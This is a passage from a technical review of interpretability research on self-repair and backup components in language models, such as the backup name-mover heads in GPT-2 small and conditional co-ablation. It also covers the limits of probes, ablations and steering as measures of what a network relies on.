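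However, other heads contributed more when they received their own output, and some showed a mix of both responses. Later components also don't seem to repair the loss of certain basic heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, although Rushing and Nanda describe this evidence as anecdotal. Some mechanisms also require a particular sequence of steps. In the indirect object task, the output of certain heads determines which name the copying heads avoid, and a later layer can't easily redo that sequence. Iterative inference may therefore explain repair for simple functions that several heads can perform, but it doesn't describe the whole network.

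McGrath and colleagues also suggest that training might occasionally disrupt a component, which would favour networks that can work without it. They call this a conjecture, and none of their experiments test it. Rescaling can be explained without such a pressure, since it follows from the way LayerNorm works.

### Layers that correct the one before

In ordinary use, a layer often reverses part of what the previous layer wrote. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* by comparing what different layers added to the residual stream on about 100,000 tokens of text. They used *cosine similarity*, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite vectors.

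In five of seven model families (Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2), the contributions of adjacent layers had an average similarity of about −0.2, and some pairs averaged −0.4. Layers further apart did not show this negative similarity. If two adjacent contributions are equally long, a similarity of −0.2 means that the second cancels a fifth of the first. Independent random vectors with as many dimensions as those in Llama 3.1 8B would rarely have a similarity beyond ±0.03.

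The pattern develops during training. It was absent from OLMo 7B after 5% of its training and began to appear by 21%. To test whether a layer responds to the one before it, Patrawala and colleagues scaled the earlier layer's contribution up and down. Doubling it made the next layer oppose it more. When they removed it, the next layer often added something similar instead, especially in the earlier layers. This looks like self-repair, but they caution that such a large change puts the model in an unnatural state and that other mechanisms may be involved.

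The correction is also selective. The researchers calculated how the next layer would respond to small changes in the directions along which the previous layer had written most strongly. In pairs of layers with correction, the responses clustered around −1, where the next layer subtracts the full change, and 0.5, where it adds another half of it.

In a direction with a response of −1, removing the earlier contribution changes nothing after the next layer, because that layer's subtraction of it disappears too. An ablation would correctly show that the decision doesn't depend on the contribution. But a researcher who looked only at the first layer's output would see a strong feature and might expect it to affect the answer.

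Patrawala and colleagues propose that one layer produces several candidate features and the next removes those that don't fit the context. For example, at the "202" in "1,808,202", a layer might produce features for hundreds, thousands and millions, and the next layer might keep only the one for millions. They did not test this idea directly. Correction between adjacent layers also can't account for all self-repair, because it was absent from GPT-2, where self-repair is well documented.

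### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Language models can also recover when the damage is in the prompt. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, Garg and Beck (2026) trained small transformers without MLP layers to continue number sequences such as 2, 4, 6, 8, using only intact sequences. They then corrupted between 10% and 90% of the numbers in new sequences and checked whether the models still gave the right continuation. They also tested five existing language models, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, on questions in which they had deleted or replaced words, scrambled spellings or inserted irrelevant sentences.

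To find where recovery happened, researchers ran each model on a corrupted prompt and replaced some of its activations with those from the intact prompt. In the first layer of a ten-layer sequence model, replacing activations at a corrupted position changed the answer's logit about 20 times as much as replacing them at an intact position. By the fourth or fifth layer, the intact positions mattered more, and near the end almost all of the effect came from the position where the model makes its prediction. The larger models showed a similar shift.

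On average across layers, removing half or even all of the heads in one layer left the sequence model's accuracy close to normal. Garg and Beck take this as evidence that no single group of heads performs the recovery. But an average over ten layers could hide one layer that matters a lot, and later layers could have compensated for the removed heads.

Recovery often failed, and a linear probe on the activations after the first layer could partly predict which corrupted prompts a language model would get wrong. Given one failure and one success, the probe assigned the higher risk to the failure 78% of the time on average. The models also behaved less linearly when they failed. When Garg and Beck used the gradient to predict how the full corruption would change the logit, the error was about eight times as large for prompts that the model got wrong. A local readout weight is therefore a poorer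 guide to the effect of large changes on those prompts.

After the ten-layer model was trained on sequences with half of the numbers corrupted, its accuracy fell to one half at 90% corruption, compared with 40% before the training. Its accuracy on intact sequences barely changed.

Garg and Beck describe this recovery as related to self-repair but distinct from it. The input itself is redundant, which is one reason for caution about calling the recovery self-repair. In a sequence that rises by a constant amount, any two intact numbers and their positions determine all the others, so a model could answer correctly by using the surviving numbers in the usual way, without any component changing its role. By contrast, a counterweight or a backup head behaves differently because another component is missing.

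### What repair does to importance scores

Researchers often rank components by how much the output changes when they remove each one. McGrath and colleagues warn that self-repair distorts these rankings, since a component can contribute a lot in the intact network but still rank low. They add that the more important components may well be the ones whose removal changes the output least.

Rushing and Nanda reply that this repair rarely matters for finding the parts of a network that perform a task. Such a search only has to separate important components from unimportant ones, and a few components usually matter far more than the rest. Partial repair lowers the importance scores of these few but leaves them near the top of the ranking.

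Suppose three heads have direct effects of 3, 0.10 and 0.06, and later components restore 70% of the loss for the first two but none for the third. Ablation then gives scores of 0.9, 0.03 and 0.06. The first head still stands out, but a search that keeps every head above 0.05 would drop the second and keep the third. Rushing and Nanda acknowledge this risk for borderline components. They also note that later components can restore all of the loss, or more, on narrow sets of prompts.

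In Pythia-410M, for example, removing heads that together contributed 0.5 to the right answer slightly increased the model's preference for that answer, so a search based on ablation could discard them all. The indirect object task is also a common test for such searches. The reply is therefore convincing for averages over general text, where repair is usually partial, but less so for the single-task studies in which researchers most often rank components.

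Comparing each component's direct effect with the result of removing it would expose cases like this one. Neither measure is enough alone, because the direct effect omits a head's effects through later components and counts signals that those components then erase. Rushing and Nanda also suggest avoiding ablation with zeros, which changes the length of the residual stream most, or keeping the LayerNorm scale fixed during the ablation. With a fixed scale, any remaining repair must come from heads and neurons that changed their output.

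## Backup components that are silent in the intact network

A backup component may contribute almost nothing until another component is removed. This makes it harder to find than a counterweight, which researchers can find without removing anything because it is active in the intact network. The best-documented backups are a group of attention heads in GPT-2 small.

### The backup heads of GPT-2 small

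Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, worked out how GPT-2 small does the indirect object task. Some heads detect that "John" appears twice and steer later heads away from it. These later heads, the three *name-mover heads*, attend to "Mary" instead and copy it to the output.

Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers at once to check whether they had missed any others. The logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads had started to copy the name. Among those with no other known role in the task, they picked the eight with the largest direct effects and called them *backup name-mover heads*. They acknowledge that the group's boundary is arbitrary. Four of the eight work much like the name movers, two copy both names equally, and two respond mainly to "John".

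Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, repeated the removal by setting the heads' outputs to zero, while Wang and colleagues had used averages. The intact logit difference on their prompts was 2.57:

| Heads removed | Separate drops added together | Drop when removed together |
|---|---|---|
| Three name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| Eight backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All eleven | 0.67 | 1.30 |

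Removing all eleven heads together lowers the logit difference by 1.9 times the sum of the drops from removing them separately. This excess is better evidence of redundancy than an excess in loss would be, because it is measured in logit difference. Even without these heads, the model keeps about half of its logit difference.

The backups are not entirely silent in the intact network. Removing all eight lowers the logit difference slightly more than removing the three name movers does. They count as backups because their total direct effect on the logit difference rises from 0.57 to 1.68 when the name movers are removed. The name movers add 2.52 in the intact network. The total for the other 133 heads rises slightly more than the backups' does, from −0.77 to +0.39, and some of that rise comes from the suppressing heads described in the previous section.

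### Why measurements of the intact network can miss a backup

Suppose our spam filter has a main link counter, a spare counter and a third unit that it never reads. Its score is

d = qm + (1 − q)s

where m is the main count, s is the spare count, and q is 1 while the main counter works and 0 when it doesn't. On an email with one link, m and s are both 1. Let the unread unit also be 1.

While the main counter works, setting either the spare or the unread unit to zero leaves d at 1. The slope of d is zero with respect to both units, since the slope for the spare is 1 − q and q is 1. The two units have the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. But if we remove the main counter, d equals s, so removing the spare as well lowers d from 1 to 0, while removing the unread unit still has no effect.

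Gong and colleagues use a construction of this kind to prove that a perfectly dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component in the intact network. Any score based only on each component's own activation, gradient and single-ablation effect must then be the same for both. The proof establishes that such networks can exist, but it doesn't show that they are common.

Their proof needs only one input, and nothing varies on a single input, so it doesn't cover correlations with the decision. We can extend the reasoning by assuming that the main counter works on every email. The spare then has a readout weight of zero, so it correlates with d only through variation it shares with the main counter, as any unread unit would. That correlation can be high or low, and an irrelevant unit can have the same correlation.

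Under the same assumption, analysing many units jointly doesn't solve the problem. A second filter could be identical except that the spare and the unread unit have swapped roles. While the main counter works, every unit in the second filter has the same activity as in the first, and every email gets the same score. We can't tell the two filters apart using regressions, covariance tables or correlations with products, because both filters produce the same data.

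Joint statistics can help if the main counter sometimes fails in ordinary use. Suppose it fails at random on 1% of emails, and the spare counts attachments, which vary independently of links but have the same average and spread. The spare's correlation with the score is only 0.01 over all emails, but 1 on the emails where the main counter failed. A researcher who knew which component was the main one could look for emails where it failed. If there were none, the researcher would have to create the failure by intervening.

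### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues do this with a method they call *conditional co-ablation*. The researcher chooses a main set of components, such as the three name movers. For every other component, the method measures the effect of removing it from the intact network, then the effect of removing it when the main set is already gone. It ranks the components by how much their effect grew.

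The size of an effect is the variance of the logit changes across the whole vocabulary, with each token weighted by its probability in the intact model. Changes that shift every logit equally don't affect this measure, and researchers can compute it without knowing the right answer.

A component's effect can grow because it interacts with one removed component or with several at once. An *interaction* is the part of a group's joint effect that the effects of its members and smaller subgroups don't account for. Suppose main heads A and B and a backup U are joined by an OR, so any one of them is enough to keep d at 1. Removing any one or two of them changes nothing, while removing all three lowers d by 1. The interaction is therefore 0 for every pair and 1 for the three together, so a search that tested only pairs would miss U.

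The joint effect of removing A, B and U is the sum of all their separate effects and interactions. The joint effect of removing only A and B is the sum of the terms that don't involve U. If we subtract the second from the first, only the terms with U remain:

effect of U once A and B are gone = effect of U alone + interaction of U with A + interaction of U with B + interaction of all three

So the change in U's effect is exactly the sum of all its interactions with the removed set, whatever the set's size. Each candidate has seven such interactions with three main heads and 1,023 with ten, but the method needs only two ablations per candidate in either case. It gives only the total, so positive and negative interactions can cancel.

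The ranking also ignores the direction of a head's effect. If a head lowers the logit difference by 1 in the intact network and raises it by 1 after the removal, and its effect is otherwise the same, its growth is zero even though its role has reversed. A head that still lowers the logit difference after the removal, but by less, has negative growth, so it falls in the ranking although it contributes to self-repair.

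### Finding the documented backups

To evaluate the ranking, Gong and colleagues used *ROC-AUC*, the probability that a randomly chosen documented backup ranks above a randomly chosen other head. A random ranking scores 0.5 on average, and a perfect one scores 1. There were 141 candidates, eight of them documented backups:

| How the heads were ranked | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|
| Effect of removal from the intact network | 0.603 |
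| Best gradient-based score in the intact network | 0.665 |
| Effect of removal after the name movers are gone | 0.758 |
| Growth in the effect of removal | 0.941 |
| Growth in the same gradient-based score | 0.938 |

The last two rows suggest that comparing the two states matters more than the choice of measure. Testing only pairwise interactions gave 0.927, so more complicated interactions added little on this task. The top eight heads in the growth ranking included four documented backups, and the top twenty typically included six. Some of the other highly ranked heads may also be backups, since Wang and colleagues did not intend their list to be exhaustive.

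The ranking depended on removing the name movers specifically. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that most closely matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change to the output. Removing each of the 16 best matches instead gave an average ROC-AUC of about 0.40, so general damage to the network doesn't reveal the backups. Removing just one of the name movers gave 0.94.

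These comparisons somewhat favour the method, because Wang and colleagues identified the backups by removing the name movers and looking for heads with large direct effects. A score that also depends on that removal has an advantage over any score from the intact network. Gong and colleagues therefore built a second reference set from the intact network alone, picking five heads that attended to and copied the right name but contributed little to the output. Growth scored 0.983 at separating these heads from the others, compared with 0.444 for single ablation.

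However, a joint statistic of the intact network did nearly as well. Ranking heads by how strongly their output size correlated with that of the name movers gave 0.93 for the documented backups and 0.955 for the second set. This is compatible with the argument about the two filters, since real backups may happen to vary with the heads they replace, and in GPT-2 small both groups respond to the same names. Part of the result reflects depth, because all eight documented backups are in the last three layers. Among heads in those layers, the correlation ranking scored 0.776 and growth scored 0.909.

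Correlated activity can therefore suggest candidates, but removal has to confirm them. Xu (2026), in *Closure-Validated Circuit Discovery in Attention Heads*, grouped attention heads by shared activity and then removed each group. Removal confirmed the groups in two models with about a billion parameters each. A third model, which routes tokens through different subnetworks, also had a statistically clear group, but removing it improved predictions.

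### Whether the recovered heads do the repair

Gong and colleagues also tested the selected heads by removing the name movers and holding the top eight heads from the growth ranking at their outputs from the intact network, so these heads could not respond to the removal. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Holding the documented backups fixed instead lowered it by 0.57, and holding eight random heads fixed lowered it by 0.27 on average, although the results for random heads varied widely.

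Another test checks whether a proposed circuit is complete. The researcher keeps only the circuit's heads and sets all the others to their average outputs. If the circuit is complete, removing the name movers from it should lower the logit difference by as much as removing them from the whole model. *Incompleteness* is the gap between these two drops. It was 0.47 for the circuit without backups, 0.24 with Gong and colleagues' top eight heads added, 0.30 with the documented backups, and 0.50 with random heads.

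A small gap doesn't prove that the added heads are the right ones. Choosing eight heads by their effect after the removal, without subtracting their effect before it, reduced the gap further, to 0.18, but only one of them was a documented backup. The test also depends on which heads the researcher removes. Wang and colleagues searched for the sets of heads whose removal would best reveal what their own circuit lacked. Although the circuit included the backups, they found a discrepancy of 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

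The backups respond gradually. When Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output by a quarter, the average effect of removing one backup rose from 0.047 to 0.062. The effect was 0.076 when they halved the output and 0.104 when they silenced the name movers completely. A small reduction might therefore reveal backups like these without pushing the network into a very unusual state, but it would miss a backup that stays off until most of the main signal is gone.

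### Other tasks and models

The evidence is weaker for heads other than the documented backups. Gong and colleagues removed four kinds of heads in GPT-2 small, each with three forms of prompt. In 11 of the 12 combinations, heads with more growth tended to do more of the measured repair. But the average rank correlation was only 0.12, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.20. The correlation was about 0.20 for name movers and 0.03 for heads that detect repeated tokens. A correlation this weak does little to show whether a particular head is a backup.

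They also tested eight other models, with up to 8 billion parameters, on repeated sequences of random tokens. The main set here was four *induction heads*, which predict the next token by finding an earlier copy of the current one and copying what followed it. In every model, removing these heads plus the ten with the most growth did more damage than removing them plus ten random heads, by a factor of 1.9 to 22. The factor averaged 6.7 across model families. Choosing the ten heads by a gradient-based score from the intact network worked just as well, averaging 6.9. The test can't distinguish backups from heads that were already important, because removing either does damage.

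The method also requires the researcher to supply the main set. Adding four unrelated heads to the name movers reduced the ROC-AUC to 0.74, so the method works less well when the researcher only partly understands the task. Gong and colleagues could check its results against documented backups only for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small.

*Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports finding almost no backup in any of four models for another task, processing animacy (roughly, whether a word refers to a living thing). The study removed the connections that each model uses for this task, then searched the rest for a replacement. The search could have missed a backup spread over many connections. Nobody yet knows how common compact backups like those in GPT-2 small are.

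### Whether a decision relies on its backups

Removing the perfectly dormant spare changes no email's score while the main link counter is working, so the score doesn't rely on the spare by the definition of reliance used so far. It would rely on the spare if the main counter failed, as a hospital's lights depend on its emergency generator only during a power cut. A claim about reliance is therefore incomplete unless we specify which other components are working.

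Philosophers of causation call a related puzzle about the main component *preemption*. *A DSEL for Studying and Explaining Causation* (2011) gives an example in which a general's order makes a private act, but a major's order would have had the same effect. The private would still act without the general's order, so a simple removal test wrongly suggests that the general's order was not the cause.

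One solution is to allow tests that change one thing while holding others as they actually were. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (2017) describes a well-known definition of cause that permits such tests. Removing the name movers while holding the backup heads at their intact outputs is one example. The drop from removing the name movers is 0.28 when the backups can respond and 0.85 when the documented ones are held fixed. The smaller drop reflects how well the damaged network compensates, while the larger one is a better estimate of what the name movers contribute in the intact network.

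In *overdetermination*, by contrast, several causes act at once and each would have been enough alone. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, argues that methods based on removing or replacing components systematically miss such causes. The two link counters joined by an OR are an example. Removing either one changes nothing, but the same is true of a main counter and a dormant spare, so single removals can't distinguish the two cases. To do that, we need to know whether the second counter contributes anything while the first one works.

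The decision relies a little on the backup heads in GPT-2 small when the network is intact, and much more after the name movers are removed. Wang and colleagues found that most of the backup heads also help to predict the next token in repeated random sequences, so "backup" describes their role in only one task.

Researchers can ignore a perfectly dormant component when predicting how the intact model will complete ordinary prompts, but not when trying to remove an ability by deleting the components that normally provide it. For instance, deleting the three name movers from GPT-2 small leaves 89% of the average logit difference in favour of the right name.

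## Population-level measures in artificial networks

Researchers can find backup components by removal only if they know which main components to remove. Population-level measures use many features at once, so they might show what a distributed decision relies on without that knowledge. In an artificial network, researchers can check a measure's result by changing the features it picks out.

Lindsay proposes testing neuroscience's tools in this way and grading each by how useful its results are. At the lowest grade, nobody can interpret the results. At the next, researchers get some intuition from them but no idea for an experiment. At the third, researchers can use the results to design an experiment, and at the highest, the experiment comes out as predicted.

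Lindsay gives the example of a network that classifies noisy images of digits. A researcher splits a layer's activity into components related to the digit and components related to the noise. If the split is right, deleting the noise components should improve classification. She also wants researchers to choose the tools and networks in advance and report every result, because unpublished failures make a tool look better than it is.

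### Correlations between whole populations

Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025), in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation*, compare pairs of observers, each of which can be a brain or a network. For each observer, they compute the weighted sum of its responses that best separates pictures from two categories, such as cars and planes. This sum is the observer's decision variable. The *decision-variable correlation* is the correlation between the two observers' sums across pictures from a single category, so it measures whether the same cars come out as more plane-like for both.

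The study used 3,200 pictures in eight categories and recordings of 100 neurons from each of two monkeys. After a correction for measurement noise, the two monkeys' decision variables correlated with each other at 0.57. The decision variables of 43 image classifiers correlated with the monkeys' at only 0.29 on average, and this correlation tended to be lower for more accurate classifiers (r = −0.70).

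This method is observational, and it assumes that each observer reads its population optimally. The monkeys were only looking at the pictures, and the classifiers had been trained on a different set of a thousand classes, so neither was making the decision modeled in the analysis. Even if they had been, two observers can have similar decision variables while reading different features. We found a correlation of 0.91 between two readouts that shared no features.

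To make the weights more stable, Qian and colleagues first reduce each population to the 25 directions with the most variance. They report that their results are robust to this choice, but in some networks such a step would discard most of what matters for the output. *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't* (2026) reports that one or two directions hold most of the variance in GPT-2's final layer. Keeping only the 32 directions with the most variance raised the model's perplexity, a measure of prediction error, from 29 to 269. In Pythia and Qwen models, by contrast, the high-variance directions were roughly the ones that mattered for the output.

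*Canonical correlation analysis* does not need a decision variable. It takes two sets of measurements, x and y, and finds the weights a and b that maximise

corr(a · x, b · y)

Canonical correlation analysis finds a weighted sum of one set of variables and a weighted sum of another that correlate as strongly as possible, then finds further pairs of sums that are uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Jin and Jia (2025), in *Embodied World Models Emerge from Navigational Task in Open-Ended Environments*, applied this to a recurrent network that had learned to find its way through mazes while seeing only the squares around it. They compared the activity of 128 hidden units with a 441-pixel image of the path. The two sums in each of the first ten pairs had a correlation above 0.8.

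Fitting so many weights can produce high correlations by chance. If activity and path were unrelated, 500 samples would still give at least 70 perfectly correlated pairs, and even with 5,000 independent samples the best pair would reach about 0.45. Jin and Jia used thousands of paths, so chance is unlikely to explain ten correlations above 0.8. Their comparison with random networks is harder to interpret because the main text gives correlations of 0.1 to 0.2 for those networks, but a caption describes strong correlations in the first few pairs.

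Jin and Jia caution that even a correlation of 0.9 could mean that the activity merely follows the behaviour, a serious possibility in a maze because every move changes what the network sees next. They therefore inserted hidden states from the best path into the network, which then settled on a successful route in about 50 steps instead of 250. The benefit disappeared when they randomised the highly correlated dimensions, but remained when they randomised all the others.

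The highly correlated dimensions can therefore guide the network. But randomising them only brought the network back to about 250 steps, the same as in an ordinary run, so this comparison doesn't show that ordinary navigation relies on them. The paper also reports that perturbing these dimensions doubled path length and halved the success rate, which would be better evidence that it does.

### Grouping features that are active together

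In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2025) use correlations to propose groups of features and interventions to test them. They ran Gemma 2 2B on prompts such as "The capital city of China is", preceded by a few examples, and recorded sparse-autoencoder latents at every layer. They kept latents that were among the five strongest at some token, and linked two latents in adjacent layers if the correlation between their activity across the prompt was above 0.9. After they discarded latents common in ordinary text, the remaining links formed separate groups.

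For most prompts, only a few groups had a large effect when removed. In the prompt about China, the model originally gave "Beijing" a probability of 97%. Removing the group for China made other capitals the most likely answers, led by "Madrid" at 39%.

They also tried to *steer* the model, which means changing its activations to produce a chosen answer. For example, they removed the China group and amplified the Nigeria group, then checked whether the model answered a question about China as if it were about Nigeria. The table shows how often this worked:

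| What they swapped | Country facts | Translation | Changes to verbs |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept (such as China for Nigeria) | 96% | 75% | 48% |
| The relation (such as capital for language) | 93% | 98% | 23% |
| Both | 90% | 64% | 19% |

The researchers chose the country groups partly because removing them changed the output in a predictable way, so the ablations alone are weak confirmation. Steering is a better test because it used differently worded prompts. Verbs scored low for several reasons. Steering towards synonyms, antonyms or past tenses never worked, while steering towards the verb's first letter worked 81% of the time.

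A successful intervention on a group doesn't show that the model relies on every latent in it. Suppose two latents in adjacent layers are active only at the word "China". Their correlation across the prompt is exactly 1, whatever their strengths and whether or not anything reads them. A group can therefore include an unread latent, and intervening on the whole group wouldn't reveal this, because removing or amplifying the group would have the same effect with or without that latent. Grouping by correlation would also separate two latents that matter jointly but are active at different words.

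### Contributions instead of activations

Another way to group units is by their effect on the output. Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) do this in *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition* with a method they call CODEC, which needs only a trained network and a set of inputs. For each image, they use *integrated gradients* to estimate how much each hidden unit contributed to the highest logit. This technique raises all the units together from a baseline, usually zero, to their actual values. A unit's contribution is its total change multiplied by the average slope of the output with respect to that unit along the way. The contributions add up to the total change in the output.

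This method can detect some redundancy that single ablations miss. For an OR of two units,

d = r₁ + r₂ − r₁r₂

When both units are on, the slope of d with respect to r₁ falls from 1 to 0 as the units rise from 0 to 1. The slope averages one half, so each unit gets half the credit, although removing either would leave d unchanged. For an XOR with both units on, the slope falls from 1 to −1 and averages zero, so neither unit gets credit, although removing either would switch d from 0 to 1. When only one unit is on, that unit gets full credit.

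Melander and colleagues calculated contributions for 50,000 images in ResNet-50, an image classifier. They added these up within each *channel*, a set of units that respond to the same pattern at different places in the image. They then used a sparse autoencoder to represent each image's contributions as a combination of a few recurring patterns, or *modes*, and did the same with activations for comparison. The two kinds of mode reproduced their data about equally well (R² of 0.85 and 0.84), but contribution modes corresponded more closely to image classes than activation modes did, especially in the middle layers.

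To test the modes, the researchers removed channels with large weights in the modes most related to a class. For the class "black widow", removing 2% of channels greatly reduced accuracy and left other classes mostly unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could classify only black widows. Across classes, the researchers needed to remove fewer channels when they chose them by contribution rather than by activation.

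CODEC therefore uses observed activity and calculated slopes, and the ablations come afterwards as a check. Its target is a single logit, so a channel that raises every logit equally is counted as contributing to the highest one, even though it doesn't affect which class wins. Using the difference between two logits would avoid this, but each pair of classes would need a separate analysis.

### Sets of units that are enough for a task

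Nam, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Task Representations in Neural Networks via Bayesian Ablation*, intervene from the start. They switch off every possible set of units in a layer and measure how well the network still does the task. Each pattern of units left on and off, which they call a *mask*, gets a probability proportional to

p / (1 − p)

where p is the network's accuracy under that mask. A unit that the task needs is on in most of the probable masks, while an irrelevant unit is on in half of them. They define a unit's *importance* as 1 minus the entropy of its on-or-off state, measured in bits. Importance is 0 for a unit that is on half the time and 1 for a unit whose state is certain.

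They tested this on ten trained copies of a small network that predicts facts about 350 animals, masking units in the layer that represents which kind of fact to predict. A unit's importance correlated with its activity at 0.661, but many highly active units had little importance. The layer's total importance correlated with its total activity at 0.922. In this network, activity was a better guide to how widely a task was distributed than to which units it needed.

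Importance can still miss redundancy, because it treats each unit separately. Suppose a network with two units has 95% accuracy when it has what it needs and 50% otherwise. The relative probabilities of the masks are then 19 and 1, which gives:

| What the network needs | Importance of unit 1 | Importance of unit 2 | Probability that both are off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit 1 | 0.71 | 0 | 2.5% |
| Both units | 0.56 | 0.56 | 4.5% |
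| Either unit | 0.07 | 0.07 | 1.7% |

In the last row, both units look nearly irrelevant. Each is off in about a third of the masks, so if they were independent, both would be off in 12% of masks, but both are off in only 1.7%. The full distribution over masks shows the redundancy that the importance scores hide.

Nam and colleagues measure such dependencies by how far the entropy of the whole distribution falls below the sum of the units' separate entropies. They find an average gap of 4.62% and conclude that the units work mostly independently. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because irrelevant units dilute the percentage. In our either-unit example the gap is 9%, but adding 18 irrelevant units shrinks it to under 1%, even though the original two are as redundant as before.

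The number of masks also doubles with every added unit, so testing them all quickly becomes infeasible. Nam and colleagues offer an approximation for larger networks, but it would have to sample the rare masks in which a whole redundant group is off.

### Directions that predict the answer but are not read

Measures that combine many features can also be misleading, because some weighted sum of the features in a large population often predicts the decision very well, even if the network does not use that sum.

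*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) gives the mathematics for a single layer. The *null space* of a weight matrix W is the set of directions v for which Wv = 0. Moving the activity along such a direction doesn't affect anything computed through W. But if an earlier layer wrote a copy of the answer there, the activity along that direction would predict the answer perfectly.

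Fitting a probe can make the problem worse. As with the two near-copies, least-squares regression divides by the variance along each direction, which magnifies sampling errors. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, show that this can turn a probe towards directions the network doesn't use. With n samples, a principal component (an eigenvector of the covariance table) that is unrelated to the target typically gets a weight of about

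σ_f / (σᵥ√n)

where σᵥ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the target. The weight becomes very large when the component hardly varies.

Suppose a target and a component each have a standard deviation of 1 and correlate at 0.5, so the component gets a weight of 0.5. With 8,000 samples, an irrelevant component with a standard deviation of 0.01 gets a typical weight of 1.1. The probe then points more along the irrelevant component than the relevant one, although the irrelevant component barely affects its predictions. Ridge regression adds λ/n to the variance in the denominator of each weight, where λ is the strength of the penalty and n is the number of samples. With λ at 10,000, the weights become 0.22 and 0.0001.

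Emneby and colleagues compared both kinds of probe with *distributed alignment search*, which learns a direction by adjusting it until swapping activity along it between two inputs changes the output as intended. One test used a small transformer that tracks the hidden state of a simple random process. The other used Llama-2-7B, an older language model, and the birth years of 8,000 people. If the researchers replace the birth-year component in the model's representation of someone born in the 1920s with the component from someone born in the 1980s, the predicted decade should move towards the 1980s.

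| | Least-squares probe | Ridge probe | Alignment search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer: prediction error | 0.0001 | 0.0040 | 0.0032 |
| Small transformer: error after intervention | 0.214 | 0.0020 | 0.0019 |
| Llama-2-7B: prediction error | 0.07 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Llama-2-7B: error after intervention | 13.7 | 7.1 | 6.4 |
| Angle from the alignment-search direction | 90° and 85° | 29° and 26° | 0° |

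The least-squares probes made the best predictions, but intervening with them had almost no effect on the output. In Llama, the error after the intervention was 13.7, the same as without it. Testing on new data revealed this problem in Llama, where the least-squares probe's prediction error rose above the ridge probe's. It did not in the small transformer, where the least-squares probe was still about eleven times as accurate as the ridge probe on held-out sequences.

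This is partly because activity in Llama varied about 13 times less along the least-squares direction than along the ridge direction, so swapping activity along it changed the activations much less. The model barely relies on the least-squares direction when we measure reliance by replacement, but it could still have a substantial readout weight along that direction.

The ridge penalty was also chosen by intervention, from about a dozen candidates. Ridge regression suppresses directions that hardly vary, but it would still give weight to a copy of the feature that the network doesn't read if that copy varied as much as the original. Emneby and colleagues also say the method isn't guaranteed to find the directions a network uses. Ridge regression doesn't simply favour high-variance directions either, since the best ridge direction in Llama largely ignored a component with about 6,700 times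 that direction's variance.

### How common unread directions are

Studies choose different concepts, models and interventions, so no overall rate is available. The broadest evidence comes from *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026), which trained probes for 50 concepts in four models. Restricting the probes to directions with a strong influence on later activity lowered their median accuracy only from 93.8% to 90.4%, but improved steering by a median of 118% in Gemma, 57% in Qwen, 23% in Mistral and 17% in Llama. Ordinary probes therefore seem quite generally to put some of their weight on ineffective directions, though how much varies between models.

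*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) found that steering had no effect on concepts that were present in a model's activations but not aligned with its output. How well the model's own output layer could read a concept from the activations predicted the success of steering in five models, with correlations of 0.86 to 0.91.

High probe accuracy may not show where a concept matters. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) found that a probe was perfectly accurate at all 32 layers of Chameleon-7B, while intervening had the largest effect at layer 5. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that many image positions in the last layers of object-counting networks contained the count, but replacing their activity had little effect on the answer.

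Probes that predict better may still be more likely to find something the model uses. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) removed three directions that predicted when models would change their answers. Even the weakest predicted significantly better than chance. Removing the directions with probe scores of 0.632 and 0.710 had no effect, while removing the one with a score of 0.778 reduced answer changes by 4.8 percentage points. Three directions are too few to establish a threshold score, and the perfect probes in Chameleon show that a high score isn't enough to establish that the model uses a direction.

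A direction can also matter when most of the features that look closest to it do not. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a probe for true and false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had instructed to answer deceptively. They ranked the latents of a sparse autoencoder by how closely they pointed along the probe, and separately by how steeply the model's True-minus-False logit difference changed with them. Only about 12% of the top latents appeared in both lists. The researchers then removed different sets:

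| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole probe direction | 18.1% |
| 16 latents chosen by alignment and activity | 17.6% |
| 16 latents near the top of both lists | 12.1% |
| 16 latents most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 latents with the steepest slopes | 5.4% |
| 16 random latents | 0.8% |

The model used this probe's direction, but alignment alone was a poor way to find the latents responsible. Some of the aligned latents were hardly active, so removing them changed little. Slope alone was no better, since a latent with a steep slope may also be nearly inactive. Removing more latents didn't always change more answers. The share of changed answers rose to 31% when 96 latents from both lists were removed, then fell to 10% when all 126 were removed, because the remaining latents pushed the answer the other way. These results come from one layer of one model.

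Like ablation, steering can put the network into an unnatural state. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* warns that such a state may activate normally inactive pathways, so the model might not ordinarily use a direction that steers it successfully.

### A test that is still missing

Artificial networks could be used to test the method of recovering readout weights from decision correlations and the full covariance table. A researcher could infer the weights, use them to predict the effects of ablations, and then perform the ablations. No published study seems to have done this in a trained network with known weights, although a wider search of the neuroscience literature might find one. The existing checks use simulated populations that mostly satisfy the method's assumptions.

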